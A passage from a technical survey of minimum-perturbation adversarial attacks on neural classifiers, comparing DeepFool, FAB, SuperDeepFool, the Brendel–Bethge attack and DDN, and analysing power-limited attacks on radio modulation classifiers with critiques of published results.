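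d_k = |f_k(x_i) − f_y(x_i)| / ‖∇f_k(x_i) − ∇f_y(x_i)‖₂

and steps to the nearest. It recomputes these distances at every iteration, so the class it heads for can change along the way. The price is one gradient per class per iteration.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared DeepFool with FGSM and with Szegedy and colleagues' L-BFGS attack. The table shows the average of ‖δ‖₂ / ‖x‖₂ and, in brackets, the time per image. The ImageNet networks ran on a graphics card and the others on a laptop.

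| Network | DeepFool | L-BFGS attack | FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 0.20 (110 ms) | 0.25 (over 4 s) | 1.0 (20 ms) |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.11 (50 ms) | 0.12 (over 2 s) | 0.39 (10 ms) |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 0.023 (1,100 ms) | 0.024 (over 50 s) | 0.12 (180 ms) |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.030 (220 ms) | 0.039 (over 7 s) | 0.13 (50 ms) |
| CaffeNet, ImageNet | 0.0027 (510 ms) | – | 0.035 (50 ms) |
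| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 0.0019 (800 ms) | – | 0.047 (80 ms) |

DeepFool typically needed fewer than three iterations. Its perturbations were up to 2.3 dB weaker than those of the L-BFGS attack, and it was at least 30 times faster. The gap to FGSM is much wider, partly because Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues ran FGSM with one ε for all images. They chose the smallest ε that fooled the network on 90% of the images, so most images received a stronger perturbation than they needed.

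A poor estimate of the distance can also hide the effect of a defence. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained the Network in Network model further on FGSM examples and measured its robustness after each pass through the data. DeepFool's distances showed that robustness fell after the first pass, but the FGSM distances did not show this drop and overstated the later improvement.

### A crossing that is not the nearest

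DeepFool is greedy: each step is the shortest way to the estimated boundary from wherever the attack has got to, which need not be a short way from x. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues say plainly that it may not find the weakest perturbation. A small example shows how it can fail even when the tangent predicts the crossing exactly. Let the margin be

m(δ) = 2 − δ₂ − δ₁²,

with δ = (0, 0) at the original input. The boundary is the parabola δ₂ = 2 − δ₁², which has its tip at (0, 2) and bends down around the input on both sides.

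At the origin the margin is 2 and its gradient is (0, −1), because δ₁² has zero slope there. The tangent is 2 − δ₂, which contains no trace of the bend. DeepFool steps to (0, 2), where the true margin is also zero, and stops with an energy of 4. But at a boundary point with δ₁² = u, the energy is

u + (2 − u)² = 4 − 3u + u²,

which falls from 4 at the tip to 1.75 at u = 1.5. The nearest boundary points are therefore about (1.22, 0.5) and (−1.22, 0.5), and DeepFool has used 3.6 dB too much power.

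At (0, 2) the perturbation meets the boundary at a right angle. The weakest perturbation must do so if the boundary is smooth there and no entry is at the edge of its valid range. Otherwise it would have a component along the boundary, and moving its end point back along the boundary would shorten it. Equivalently, the perturbation must point along −∇m at the crossing. This condition is necessary but not sufficient for a minimum, since the tip of the parabola satisfies it as well as the two nearest points.

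Curvature separates the two cases. A circle centred on the input and drawn through a right-angle crossing is tangent to the boundary there. If the boundary bends towards the input more tightly than the circle does, it passes inside the circle, closer to the input. At its tip, the parabola has a radius of curvature of ½, while the circle has radius 2, so the tip is farther from the input than nearby boundary points are.

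On large networks, DeepFool's perturbations often don't even meet the decision boundary at a right angle. In *SuperDeepFool*, Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2023) measured the cosine of the angle between the perturbation and the gradient at its end point. When the perturbation's size is at a minimum, this cosine should have an absolute value of 1. On CIFAR-10, DeepFool's cosine was 0.89 for a small LeNet, 0.14 for a ResNet-18 and 0.21 for a wide ResNet. A cosine of 0.14 is an angle of 82 degrees, so the perturbation runs almost along the boundary.

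### Two perpendiculars to the same plane

The slant arises because DeepFool computes each step from the current point x_i, without reference to the original input x. The tangent at x_i is zero on a plane (a line, in two dimensions) that approximates the boundary. Let p be the point on this plane nearest to x_i, and q the point nearest to x. DeepFool always moves to p. If the boundary were flat, q would be the better choice, because it is the closest point on the plane to x. But the tangent is reliable only near x_i, and q may be far from there.

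The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack, SuperDeepFool and the Brendel–Bethge attack all use q. They differ mainly in how far they move from p towards q, and in where they start.

### The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, choose a point between p and q. Leaving out a small extrapolation, the step of their attack, FAB, is

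x_(i+1) = (1 − α)p + αq, with α = min( ‖p − x_i‖ / (‖p − x_i‖ + ‖q − x‖), α_max ).

When x_i is close to the plane, α is small and the attack stays where the tangent is accurate. α_max is 0.1 on MNIST and CIFAR-10, so each step is pulled only mildly towards q. FAB also extends both perpendiculars by 5% to cross the boundary sooner. If pixels have limits, FAB finds the nearest point on the plane that respects them, whereas DeepFool ignores the limits and clips afterwards.

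When the label changes, FAB records the perturbation, shrinks it to 90% of its length, and continues from there, usually for 100 iterations. The attack repeatedly crosses the boundary while the pull towards q draws it closer to x. At the end, a short search along the line from x to the best point found removes most of the remaining overshoot.

The first run starts at x. Each restart begins at a random point whose distance from x is half that of the best adversarial example so far. Restarts made little difference on an ordinary MNIST network, where accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 1.5 was 7.8% after one run and 7.0% after a hundred. On an MNIST network hardened against max-norm attacks, accuracy fell from 47.0% after one run to 20.6% after ten and 12.2% after a hundred. Single runs on that network evidently often missed the nearest boundary crossing.

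Croce and Hein report mean distances of 4.95 for DeepFool, 1.76 for Carlini and Wagner's penalty attack and 1.12 for FAB on the same hardened network. FAB's perturbations therefore had 12.9 dB less power than DeepFool's and 3.9 dB less than the penalty attack's. On ordinary networks, the penalty attack did about as well as FAB, but DeepFool needed 1.1 dB more power on MNIST and 2.5 dB more on CIFAR-10. For 1,000 MNIST digits, FAB took 161 seconds with ten restarts and 1,613 seconds with a hundred, compared with 944 seconds for the penalty attack.

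PGD with ten restarts was a stronger attack than FAB on a reduced version of ImageNet, giving a lower robust accuracy in 14 of 15 ℓ2 tests, although the average gap was only 1.5 percentage points. FAB also needs much more computation on data sets with many classes because, like DeepFool, it computes a gradient for each class. Croce and Hein therefore offer a version that considers one wrong class per run, starting with the second-ranked class and moving down the ranking with each restart.

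A distilled network's inflated logits do not change the steps these tangent methods take, because m and ∇m grow by the same factor, which cancels.

### SuperDeepFool

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues go all the way to q. Their attack first runs DeepFool until the label changes. It then computes the gradient g at the point z that DeepFool has reached and replaces z by

x + ((z − x)·g / ‖g‖₂²) g.

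This keeps only the part of the perturbation along the gradient. If z is exactly on the boundary, the result is q. The boundary is curved, so the new point may be classified correctly again. If it is, the attack runs DeepFool again from there and repeats the correction until a corrected point is misclassified. A line search then moves that point back to the boundary.

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues tried several ways of combining the two operations. On a small CIFAR-10 network, DeepFool's median distance was 0.15 with 14 gradients. Correcting after every tangent step gave 0.13 with 22 gradients, and correcting three times after every tangent step gave 0.14 with 26. A single correction after each complete run of DeepFool worked best, with a median of 0.10 and 32 gradients. They speculate that repeated corrections undo DeepFool's progress towards the boundary by shortening the perturbation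 too much.

Some of SuperDeepFool's improvement over DeepFool comes from avoiding overshoot. On a wide ResNet for CIFAR-10, adding only a line search to DeepFool reduced its median distance from 0.19 to 0.16, or by 1.5 dB. SuperDeepFool with a line search reached 0.09, a further reduction of 5 dB. The change of direction therefore accounts for most of the gain on that network.

SuperDeepFool's lead over slower attacks is smaller. On a ResNet-50 for ImageNet, it reached a median distance of 0.09 with 37 gradients, while ALMA, the penalty attack that adapts its weight during the run, reached 0.10 with 100, and FAB reached 0.10 with 900. Since the medians are rounded to two decimals, the lead in distance could be anything from almost nothing to 1.8 dB, but SuperDeepFool clearly used far fewer gradients. Carlini and Wagner's attack used more than 82,000 and reached only 0.21.

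SuperDeepFool fooled a heavily defended MNIST network on every digit, with a median distance of 1.37 and 52 gradients. The median was 5.31 for DeepFool and 3.34 for FAB. ALMA had a lower median, 1.26, but used 1,000 gradients. The same comparison lists 1.46 for DDN, well above the 0.97 that Rony and colleagues reported on what appears to be the same network. If the 0.97 figure is right, SuperDeepFool's median was 3 dB above the best known result there.

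SuperDeepFool's perturbations also do not fully meet the condition that inspired them. Its cosines were 0.92, 0.72 and 0.80 (the last an angle of 37 degrees) on the three networks where DeepFool scored 0.89, 0.14 and 0.21. Part of the shortfall may arise because many networks are piecewise linear, so the nearest boundary point can lie on a crease where two flat pieces meet. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues prove convergence results for the tangent step and the correction separately, but not for the two in alternation.

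### Starting on the wrong side

DeepFool and SuperDeepFool start at x, and even FAB's restarts begin near it. Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2019), in *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation*, start from an input that the model already misclassifies, which may be far from x. In their experiments, this was the sample closest to x that the model put in a different class. The attack finds a point on the boundary with a binary search of at most ten steps along the line between the two inputs, then follows the boundary towards x.

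The idea of walking along the boundary comes from the Boundary Attack in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017), which uses no gradients. Brendel and colleagues use the gradient of the margin to estimate the boundary's direction, and choose each step s by solving

minimise ‖x − (x_i + s)‖₂ subject to m(x_i) + ∇m(x_i)·s = 0 and ‖s‖₂² ≤ r,

with all pixels in their valid range. The equation keeps the next point on the tangent plane. The limit r defines a trust region, the neighbourhood in which the attacker relies on the tangent. Without pixel limits, the solution is easy to picture: the attack goes to p and then moves along the plane towards q, until it reaches q or the edge of the trust region.

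Brendel and colleagues argue that staying near the boundary helps against gradient masking, because gradients there are more reliable. The attack also needs no penalty weight, because every point it visits is close to a valid solution.

They tested it on six networks, five of them defended, with 1,000 inputs each. On the MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had hardened against max-norm attacks, the median ℓ2 distance was 1.15, compared with 3.24 for Carlini and Wagner's attack, a gap of 9 dB. The gap was 4.7 dB on an MNIST network with a provable defence and less than 1 dB on the other four, including a distilled MNIST network where the medians were 1.07 and 1.09.

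The attack generally came close to its final distance after 10 to 20 queries, while Carlini and Wagner's often needed several hundred. These figures are somewhat optimistic for both attacks, since Brendel and colleagues tried many settings with five repetitions each and kept the best. Using a single setting and a single repetition made results 15 to 19% worse, much as it did for the older attacks. But the new attack was far less sensitive to bad settings. Making the trust region a hundred times too large or too small worsened results by less than 15%, whereas a tenfold error in the penalty attack's settings worsened them by almost 50%.

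### Which attacks leave the tip of the parabola?

At every point on the parabola's vertical axis, the gradient is (0, −1) and the tangent is zero on the horizontal line δ₂ = 2. The nearest point on this line is (0, 2), whether the attacker measures from the current point or from the original input. So p and q coincide, and choosing between them cannot move the attack sideways.

SuperDeepFool returns (0, 2), as DeepFool does, because this perturbation already lies along the gradient and so the correction removes nothing. FAB's first run also fails. It moves up and down the axis, crossing the boundary at the tip each time, and its final search returns (0, 2).

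FAB escapes with its first restart. The best distance so far is 2, so the new run begins at a random point at distance 1, which is almost certainly off the axis. From (0.71, 0.71), the first crossing has an energy of 2.19, the second has 1.92, and later ones approach 1.75. Starting very close to the axis also works, because the sideways displacement grows by about half with each iteration near the tip.

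A small nudge away from x would also bring SuperDeepFool close to the minimum, though the published algorithm always starts at x. If DeepFool starts from (0.1, 0), it crosses the boundary and stops at (0.48, 1.91), with an energy of 3.89. SuperDeepFool's correction, still measured from the original input, moves this point to (1.19, 1.23), and the line search then reduces the energy to 2.02, only 0.6 dB above the minimum. DeepFool alone gains almost nothing from the nudge.

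The Brendel–Bethge attack escapes without a restart unless its starting sample lies on the axis. If the sample is at (1, 3), the binary search finds the boundary at (0.56, 1.68), where the energy is 3.15. The energy then falls steadily along the parabola to 1.75, so small enough steps lead to the nearest point. A sample to the left of the axis leads to the mirror image of that point, which is just as close.

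The parabola is an easy test, since any sideways movement from the tip leads downhill. The earlier example with a small disc of errors is harder because the disc's edge does not connect to the main boundary, so an attack that follows the main boundary will never reach it. About one in nine of FAB's restarts would land inside the disc, but as with Carlini and Wagner's random starts, that fraction shrinks fast as the dimension grows.

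## Minimum-power perturbations against radio signal classifiers

The squared ℓ2 norm of a perturbation to a radio signal is the energy that the attacker must deliver to the receiver. For images, the norm is only a rough guide to how visible the perturbation is.

A radio transmitter sends bits by varying the amplitude, phase or frequency of a wave, and the modulation is the rule that turns bits into those variations. BPSK, for example, sends one bit at a time by switching between two opposite phases, while QAM16 sends four bits at a time using 16 combinations of amplitude and phase. Automatic modulation classification identifies the modulation from a short stretch of received signal. Radios that share a frequency band use it to recognise other transmitters, and eavesdroppers use it as a step towards reading a message.

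Neural networks for this task usually take raw samples as input. Each sample is a pair of numbers, I and Q, that give the wave's amplitude and phase at one instant. Most of the attacks below target networks trained on RML2016.10A, a public set of 220,000 simulated signals with 11 modulations and signal-to-noise ratios (SNR) from −20 to 18 dB. Each signal has 128 samples, so x has 256 entries. The usual target is VT-CNN2, a small network with two convolutional and two fully connected layers.

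### Why power is the cost

An attacker's transmitter has limited power, and a stronger perturbation is easier to detect. *A Deep Ensemble-based Wireless Receiver Architecture for Mitigating Adversarial Attacks* (2021) accounts for both by modeling an attacker who looks for the weakest perturbation that causes an error, subject to a cap on total power.

Noise at the receiver helps hide a perturbation. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep-Learning Based Radio Signal Classification* (Sadeghi and Larsson, 2018) therefore measures the perturbation-to-noise ratio (PNR), which in decibels is the PSR plus the SNR. It treats a perturbation as nearly imperceptible up to a PNR of 0 dB. That allows a PSR of −10 dB at an SNR of 10 dB, but only −18 dB at an SNR of 18 dB. *Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning-Based Classifiers of Wireless Signals* (Zhang, Krunz and Ditzler, 2024) instead uses a fixed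 limit of −10 dB, because an existing detector can find interference at that level.

A limit on the change to each entry, such as FGSM's ε, is hard to interpret without knowing the signal's amplitude. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, a PSR of −10 dB corresponded to an ε of about 0.25 on their own Wi-Fi, LTE and 5G signals but only 0.002 on RML2016.10A.

### One line search per class

Sadeghi and Larsson's attack computes one gradient for each class. For class k, it takes the gradient of the loss with k as the label, scales it to length 1, and moves the signal in the opposite direction, which makes k more likely. It finds how far to move by bisection, starting with the interval from 0 to a maximum length p_max. If the model still classifies the signal correctly at the midpoint, the midpoint becomes the new lower limit; otherwise it becomes the new upper limit. After ten tests, the remaining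 interval is about a thousandth of p_max. The attack repeats this for every class and keeps the shortest successful step.

The direction is closely related to DeepFool's. With p_j the model's probability for class j, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss for target k is

Σ_j p_j ∇f_j(x) − ∇f_k(x).

If the model is confident in the true class y, p_y is close to 1 and this gradient is nearly ∇f_y − ∇f_k. The attack moves against it, so it goes almost exactly along ∇f_k − ∇f_y, the direction of DeepFool's first step towards class k. The attack finds the step length by bisection instead of DeepFool's formula, so it avoids overshooting when the tangent is inaccurate. But it never recomputes the gradient, so it can't correct a poor direction. On the parabola of the previous section, it would also stop at the tip, with 3.6 dB too much power.

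When the perturbation had about as much power as the noise, VT-CNN2 misclassified every signal at all three SNRs that Sadeghi and Larsson tested. Perturbations one or more orders of magnitude below the noise still reduced its accuracy considerably.

### How much better than jamming?

Sadeghi and Larsson report that adversarial perturbations reduce a classifier's accuracy far more than a conventional jammer's random noise at equal power. They made this comparison with a universal perturbation, a single vector added to every signal. To build it, they collected the gradient directions for a sample of signals and took the first principal component, the direction along which those gradients vary most. At a perturbation-to-signal ratio (PSR) of −10 dB, it halved VT-CNN2's accuracy. The attack that searches separately for each signal should beat noise by more, since it can adapt to the signal, but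 they did not plot that comparison.

*Evaluating Adversarial Evasion Attacks in the Context of Wireless Communications* (Flowers, Buehrer and Headley, 2019) compared FGSM with Gaussian noise. At a PSR of −10 dB, FGSM reduced the accuracy of a VT-CNN2-type network to below that of random guessing. Gaussian noise needed 8 dB more power for the same effect.

This is well below the linear estimate, in which a random direction needs about 24 dB more power than the minimum when n = 256, and a sign step about 2 dB more than the minimum. The estimate is for the weakest perturbation for each signal, whereas Flowers and colleagues applied one power level to all of them. A long sign step also relies on a gradient that may no longer be accurate, while strong noise can make a modulation hard to recognise simply by obscuring the signal. Both effects would narrow the gap between random noise and the sign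 step.

### DeepFool's steps applied to signals

Ke and Wang (2022), in *Minimum Power Adversarial Attacks in Communication Signal Modulation Classification with Deep Learning*, repeat the tangent step toward the nearest estimated class boundary until the label changes. These are the same steps as DeepFool's, though they do not cite the DeepFool paper. They describe the result as "theoretically minimal", which is true for a linear classifier but not for the networks they attack.

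They trained three networks on RML2016.10A, VT-CNN2 and two taken from image recognition, VGG11 and ResNet18. Each input signal was a 2 × 128 array. They reported results for SNRs from 0 to 18 dB because the networks classify noisier signals poorly even without an attack. The table gives each network's accuracy without an attack and the PSR, in decibels, that each attack needed. The first figure in each cell is for ordinary training and the second for adversarial training.

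| | VT-CNN2 | VGG11 | ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without attack | 63% → 36% | 69% → 75% | 70% → 75% |
| Ke and Wang's attack | −24.80 → −17.74 | −21.23 → −17.98 | −21.16 → −16.78 |
| PGD | −16 → −9.12 | −11.18 → −7.86 | −16.25 → −9.06 |
| FGSM | −12 → −12 | −10 → −4 | −12 → −12 |
| White noise | +12 → +8 | +10 → +8 | +12 → +9 |

Ke and Wang's perturbations have about 100 times less power than the signals, though the two describe the perturbations as about 100 times smaller "in magnitude". At a PSR of −21.16 dB, a perturbation has 130 times less power than the signal, but its typical entry is only about 11 times smaller. On VT-CNN2, the factors are 302 for power and 17 for the typical entry.

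### Is the comparison fair?

On ResNet18, Ke and Wang's attack appears to need 9.2 dB less power than FGSM and 4.9 dB less than PGD. Part of that difference probably comes from how they measured it.

Their attack stops separately for each signal, so −21.16 dB is an average of individual minima. They do not explain how they set the power of the other attacks. The whole-number values for FGSM and noise suggest that they raised one power level for all signals until accuracy stopped falling, at about 9%. With 11 equally common classes, a network that gives the same answer to every input has that accuracy.

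If an attacker uses the same perturbation power for every signal, that power has to be high enough for the most resistant ones. Suppose half the signals need −40 dB and the other half −20 dB. The average is −30 dB if taken in decibels, or −23 dB if the powers are averaged before conversion. The lowest common level that makes the classifier misclassify every signal is −20 dB. The reported power for the same perturbation directions can therefore differ by 10 dB, depending on how the attacker scales them and reports the result.

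Real signals vary at least this much. Ke and Wang also list the PSR needed for each modulation on one network, which they do not name:

| Modulation | PSR needed |
|---|---|
| AM-DSB | −43.10 dB |
| QAM16 | −40.28 dB |
| 8PSK | −37.29 dB |
| QAM64 | −32.98 dB |
| QPSK | −32.73 dB |
| WBFM | −30.84 dB |
| AM-SSB | −30.56 dB |
| BPSK | −25.65 dB |
| GFSK | −25.20 dB |
| PAM4 | −23.73 dB |
| CPFSK | −20.05 dB |

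The average of these figures is −31.1 dB, 11 dB below the figure for CPFSK. That difference is larger than the attack's apparent lead over FGSM on ResNet18. The lead could therefore be an artefact, and the published numbers don't show whether it comes from better directions or better scaling. A test of this would shorten each FGSM and PGD perturbation until it only just caused an error, then average the results for all the attacks in the same way. Sadeghi and Larsson's attack already scales each perturbation separately, so it would have been the natural attack to compare.

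The white-noise figure also calls for caution. Flowers and colleagues needed a PSR of −10 dB for FGSM to reduce accuracy to chance, close to Ke and Wang's −12 dB, but their Gaussian noise did so at −2 dB, compared with Ke and Wang's +12 dB. Although the experiments used different signals and may have used different stopping rules, a 14 dB disagreement is too large for either figure to serve as a general measure of the advantage over jamming.

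The differences between modulations seem more reliable, since they fit what engineers know about the signals. Under attack, the networks mostly confuse QAM16 with QAM64, QPSK with 8PSK, BPSK with PAM4, and AM-DSB with AM-SSB. These pairs are closely related, so a small change can turn one into a plausible example of the other. Flowers and colleagues found a similar gap between two individual signals, where FGSM fooled their network from about −30 dB upwards on a QAM16 signal but needed about −15 dB on a BPSK signal.

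### The effect of adversarial training

Ke and Wang retrained each network with a loss that weighted clean signals and FGSM examples equally. Their own attack then needed 7.1 dB more power on VT-CNN2, 3.3 dB more on VGG11 and 4.4 dB more on ResNet18. Accuracy on clean signals rose for the two larger networks but fell from 63% to 36% for VT-CNN2, so its gain in robustness is of little practical use. Ke and Wang attribute the drop to VT-CNN2's limited capacity.

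They say that adversarial training also helps against white noise, but in their results the noise power needed to fool the networks fell by 2 to 4 dB on all three. The power FGSM needed stayed at −12 dB on two of the networks, even though those networks had been trained on FGSM examples.

The gains against Ke and Wang's own attack are also uncertain, because adversarial training can make the boundary harder for DeepFool to follow without moving it as far away as the gains suggest.

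### Golden Ratio Search

*Golden Ratio Search* (Sadhukhan, Shankar and Kalyani, 2024) keeps Sadeghi and Larsson's directions and changes only which point in the interval each line search tests. Its attack, GRS, tests a point 61.8% of the way up, a fraction taken from the golden ratio, instead of the midpoint.

The golden ratio is useful for finding the lowest point of a function with a single dip because the search can reuse an earlier evaluation at every step. GRS only checks whether the label has changed, so it gets no such benefit. If the boundary is equally likely to lie anywhere in the interval, splitting at the golden ratio is about 4% slower than bisection on average.

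But GRS is faster when the search for a class fails. The model then classifies the input correctly at every test, and GRS keeps only the top 38% of the interval each time, compared with 50% for bisection, so it needs 28% fewer tests. If the boundary is very close to x, GRS needs 44% more tests than bisection. With 24 classes and a small p_max, many of the searches are likely to fail, which would explain why, on five networks, GRS took 12 to 21% less time than Sadeghi and Larsson's attack.

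The two attacks leave the classifiers with almost the same accuracy, as one would expect, since they search the same directions. In the direct comparison, accuracy is 0.06 to 0.6 percentage points lower under GRS than under the older attack. This difference is doubtful for two of the five networks, because the paper's main table lists exactly the same accuracy for GRS as the direct comparison lists for the older attack.

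Sadhukhan and colleagues tested GRS on RML2018.01A, a larger data set with 24 modulations and 1,024 samples per signal. At an SNR of 10 dB, GRS reduced the accuracy of the network MCNet to 13.0%, compared with 17.9% for FGSM, 16.2% for PGD and 14.7% for Carlini and Wagner's attack. On RMLResNet, however, accuracy was 28.0% under GRS, 17.1% under PGD and 6.6% under Carlini and Wagner's attack. Carlini and Wagner's attack ran for 100 iterations and used perturbations about nine times as large by the paper's measure. Because it is designed to find small perturbations, this suggests that its settings were poor.

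These results don't show how much power GRS saves, even though the paper presents it as a minimum-power attack. The paper measures a perturbation's size by dividing its largest entry by the signal's largest entry. This ratio was between 0.030 and 0.037 for GRS, and 0.0358 throughout for FGSM and PGD because Sadhukhan and colleagues fixed ε at 0.05 for both attacks. A perturbation along the gradient can have much less power than a sign step with the same largest entry, so GRS could save more power than these values suggest.

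The scores also conflict with the algorithm as written. The algorithm limits the perturbation's ℓ2 norm to 0.05, so no entry could exceed 0.05 and the score could not exceed FGSM's. But the score did exceed FGSM's on two networks, at 0.0368 and 0.0370. The code apparently scaled the perturbation differently, and one can't convert the scores to power without knowing how.

### When a larger step stops working

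Bisection and GRS both assume that if a step of some length causes a misclassification, every longer step in the same direction does too. This is true for a two-class linear model, but on a neural network a longer step can leave the misclassified region and reach one where the model's answer is correct again.

Suppose that p_max = 8 and that, along some direction, the model misclassifies the signal for step lengths between 1 and 3 and again above 5.5. Bisection first tests 4, where the model is correct, and discards all shorter steps. It then converges to 5.5, which needs 14.8 dB more power than a step of 1. GRS first tests 4.94, where the model is also correct, so it discards the shorter steps too.

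If p_max is lowered to 5, bisection succeeds because its first test, at 2.5, falls inside the nearer region. GRS first tests 3.09, just beyond that region, and then moves up towards 5, where the model still classifies the signal correctly. It therefore returns a perturbation of length 5 that doesn't fool the model. So whether the attack finds the weak perturbation can depend on p_max and the splitting point, neither of which is related to the model.

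Flowers and colleagues show a milder case in a real network. As they increased FGSM's power on the QAM16 signal, the margin fell below zero and later rose. At the highest power, the margin was still slightly negative and the network labelled the signal QAM64. A little larger rise would have restored the correct label and caused bisection to give a wrong answer.

An attacker can reduce the risk by testing a series of lengths in increasing order, then bisecting the first interval in which the label changes. This needs more forward passes but no extra gradients. It can still miss a region narrower than the spacing between tests, and it does not correct a poor direction.

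### Noise after the attack

So far the attacker has controlled exactly what the classifier receives. Flowers and colleagues call this direct access and point out that it assumes a compromised receiver. They distinguish it from two over-the-air attacks. In one, a transmitter perturbs its own signal so that an eavesdropper can't identify it. In the other, a separate device transmits the perturbation.

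Noise affects a minimum-power attack more than one that uses more power than it needs. The minimum-power perturbation ends on the decision boundary or just beyond it, so on a linear model fresh noise restores the correct classification about half the time. If the noise has standard deviation σ in each entry, lengthening the perturbation by 1.64σ raises the success rate to 95%. For a 256-entry signal at an SNR of 10 dB and a perturbation at −21.16 dB, this requires 2.7 dB more power.

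Noise can sometimes undo an adversarial perturbation against a neural network. Flowers and colleagues took a BPSK signal that the network misclassified after an FGSM attack at a PSR of −10 dB, and ran 1,000 trials with added noise at each SNR. At an SNR of 17 dB, the network classified the signal correctly in at least a quarter of the trials. Once the noise had half the perturbation's power, the average margin was positive again. Zero-mean noise can't raise the average margin of a linear model, so this recovery comes from the network's nonlinearity, and the region of misclassification around that signal is evidently limited. The QPSK signal they tested was sensitive to noise but stayed misclassified, and 8PSK and QAM16 signals did not show the effect.

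A transmitter that disguises its own signal also risks causing bit errors at its intended receiver, because the perturbation reaches that receiver too. With BPSK, a PSR of −4 dB reduced the eavesdropper's accuracy to about zero without a noticeable rise in bit errors, but only at SNRs above 15 dB. At a more ordinary SNR of 10 dB, a transmitter using a PSR of −8 dB had to raise its power by about 2 dB to keep its original error rate. For QPSK, pushing the eavesdropper's accuracy below 20% required about 4 dB more power. *The Best Defense Is a Good Offense* (2019) studies the same trade-off and reports a perturbation size, found by trying several, that made modulations much harder to identify while keeping bit errors acceptable.

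### What the channel does to a perturbation

A separate attacker's signal weakens with distance on its way to the receiver, and reflections alter its amplitude and phase. *Channel-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Classifiers* (Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues, 2020) models these effects by multiplying entry j of the perturbation by a complex number h_j. In the paper's simulations, distance alone reduced the amplitude by a factor of about 500, and random fading altered the signal further.

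The linear example from the first section, with weights (1, 7) and a margin of 20, shows why the attacker has to know the channel. The weakest perturbation that brings the margin to zero is (−0.4, −2.8). If the channel reverses the second entry, the receiver gets (−0.4, +2.8) and the margin rises to 39.2. If the channel instead weakens the second entry tenfold, the margin falls only to 17.6.

In the second case the attacker has several ways to reach the boundary:

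| Method | Transmitted perturbation | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Amplify the original perturbation | (−3.4, −23.7) | 575 |
| Undo the channel by dividing by h_j | (−0.4, −28) | 784 |
| Multiply the gradient by h_j | (−13.4, −9.4) | 268 |

Dividing by h_j delivers the intended perturbation exactly, but uses most of the power on the entry that the channel weakens most. Multiplying by h_j is optimal for a linear model. The channel effectively changes the weights from (1, 7) to (1, 0.7), and the weakest perturbation that fools the model lies along the new weights. If the channel is complex, the attacker multiplies by the conjugate of h_j, which also cancels the phase shift.

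Kim and colleagues found the same ordering on VT-CNN2 at an SNR of 10 dB. At low PNR, Sadeghi and Larsson's attack, which ignores the channel, did little better than no attack. Dividing the perturbation by the channel worked less well than multiplying it by the channel's conjugate. A perturbation designed for one receiver had no effect on another with a different channel, but a joint design that weighted both channels could fool both receivers.

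However, their attack uses bisection only to choose the class that needs the least power, then transmits at the full power limit, so it is not a true minimum-power attack. The surplus gives some protection against noise, but if success is not monotone in power, full power can fail where less would have worked. *Adversarial Attacks with Multiple Antennas Against Deep Learning-Based Modulation Classifiers* (2020) extends the method to an attacker with several antennas, who gives more power to the antennas with better channels.

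### Timing, and not knowing the signal

A perturbation made for one signal also has to be aligned with it in time. If the perturbation's samples are uncorrelated, shifting it by even one sample makes it nearly perpendicular to the gradient, so it works no better than one in a random direction. Real perturbations probably vary more smoothly, so small shifts should weaken them less. Zhang and colleagues simulated shifts within and across windows, and report that low-power attacks still reduced accuracy significantly.

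Universal perturbations avoid most of the problem. Sadeghi and Larsson shifted a universal perturbation by random amounts, wrapping the end around to the beginning, and found it nearly as damaging as when it was aligned. Zhang and colleagues write that this does not hold for shifts by a fraction of a window, but Sadeghi and Larsson's wrapped shifts of a 128-sample vector are shifts of that kind. Both claims can be true only if the wrapping matters, as it might when a continuous transmission runs into the next window.

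Sadeghi and Larsson's perturbation also worked when they designed it on a different network and applied it to VT-CNN2 with random shifts. Zhang and colleagues found a clearer loss of effectiveness with FGSM perturbations made for individual signals. An attacker who knew the network's general structure but not its weights did almost as well as one who knew everything, while an attacker with a different type of network did noticeably worse. Even then, FGSM was more effective than noise of equal power.

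In Kim and colleagues' simulations, a universal perturbation designed for the exact channel, without knowledge of the exact signal, did more damage than attacks that used the exact signal but only the channel's statistical distribution.

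## DDN, FMN and attacks that adjust the size limit as they run

Sadeghi and Larsson's attack on radio classifiers fixes a direction first and then searches for the shortest step that works along it. Carlini and Wagner's penalty attack lets direction and length change together, but has to find the constant c that balances the perturbation's size against misclassification. A third approach sets a limit ε on the perturbation's size and adjusts it during the run. Each iteration takes a gradient step towards an error and projects the result back to the limit. The attacker lowers ε after a success, to look for a smaller perturbation, and raises it after a failure. This is much like PGD with a changing ε, and it needs only one run.

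Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018) proposed this approach in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* because a good c is hard to guess. On MNIST, the best c for individual digits ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, a factor of 65,536. A size limit needs no such search, because the model's predicted label is enough to decide whether to raise or lower the limit.

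### One iteration of DDN

Their attack, DDN, starts at δ = 0 with ε = 1 and repeats four operations:

1. Compute the gradient of the cross-entropy loss at the current point, and check whether the model misclassifies that point.
2. Rescale the gradient to length α and add it to δ.
3. Multiply ε by 0.95 if the point was misclassified, or by 1.05 if it was not.
4. Rescale δ to length ε, then clip the pixels to their valid range.

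At the end, DDN returns the weakest perturbation that caused an error. The step length α falls from 1 to 0.01 along half a cosine wave:

α_k = α_K + ½(α₀ − α_K)(1 + cos(πk/K)),

where K is the number of iterations. Halfway through the run α is still 0.505, but after nine tenths of it α is 0.034.

Rony and colleagues chose 5% because of how image files store brightness. The smallest change a file can store is one level in one entry, which has a norm of 1/255. They round the image at every iteration, so they wanted ε to be able to fall to 1.5/255. A hundred reductions of 5% bring it from 1 to about that value.

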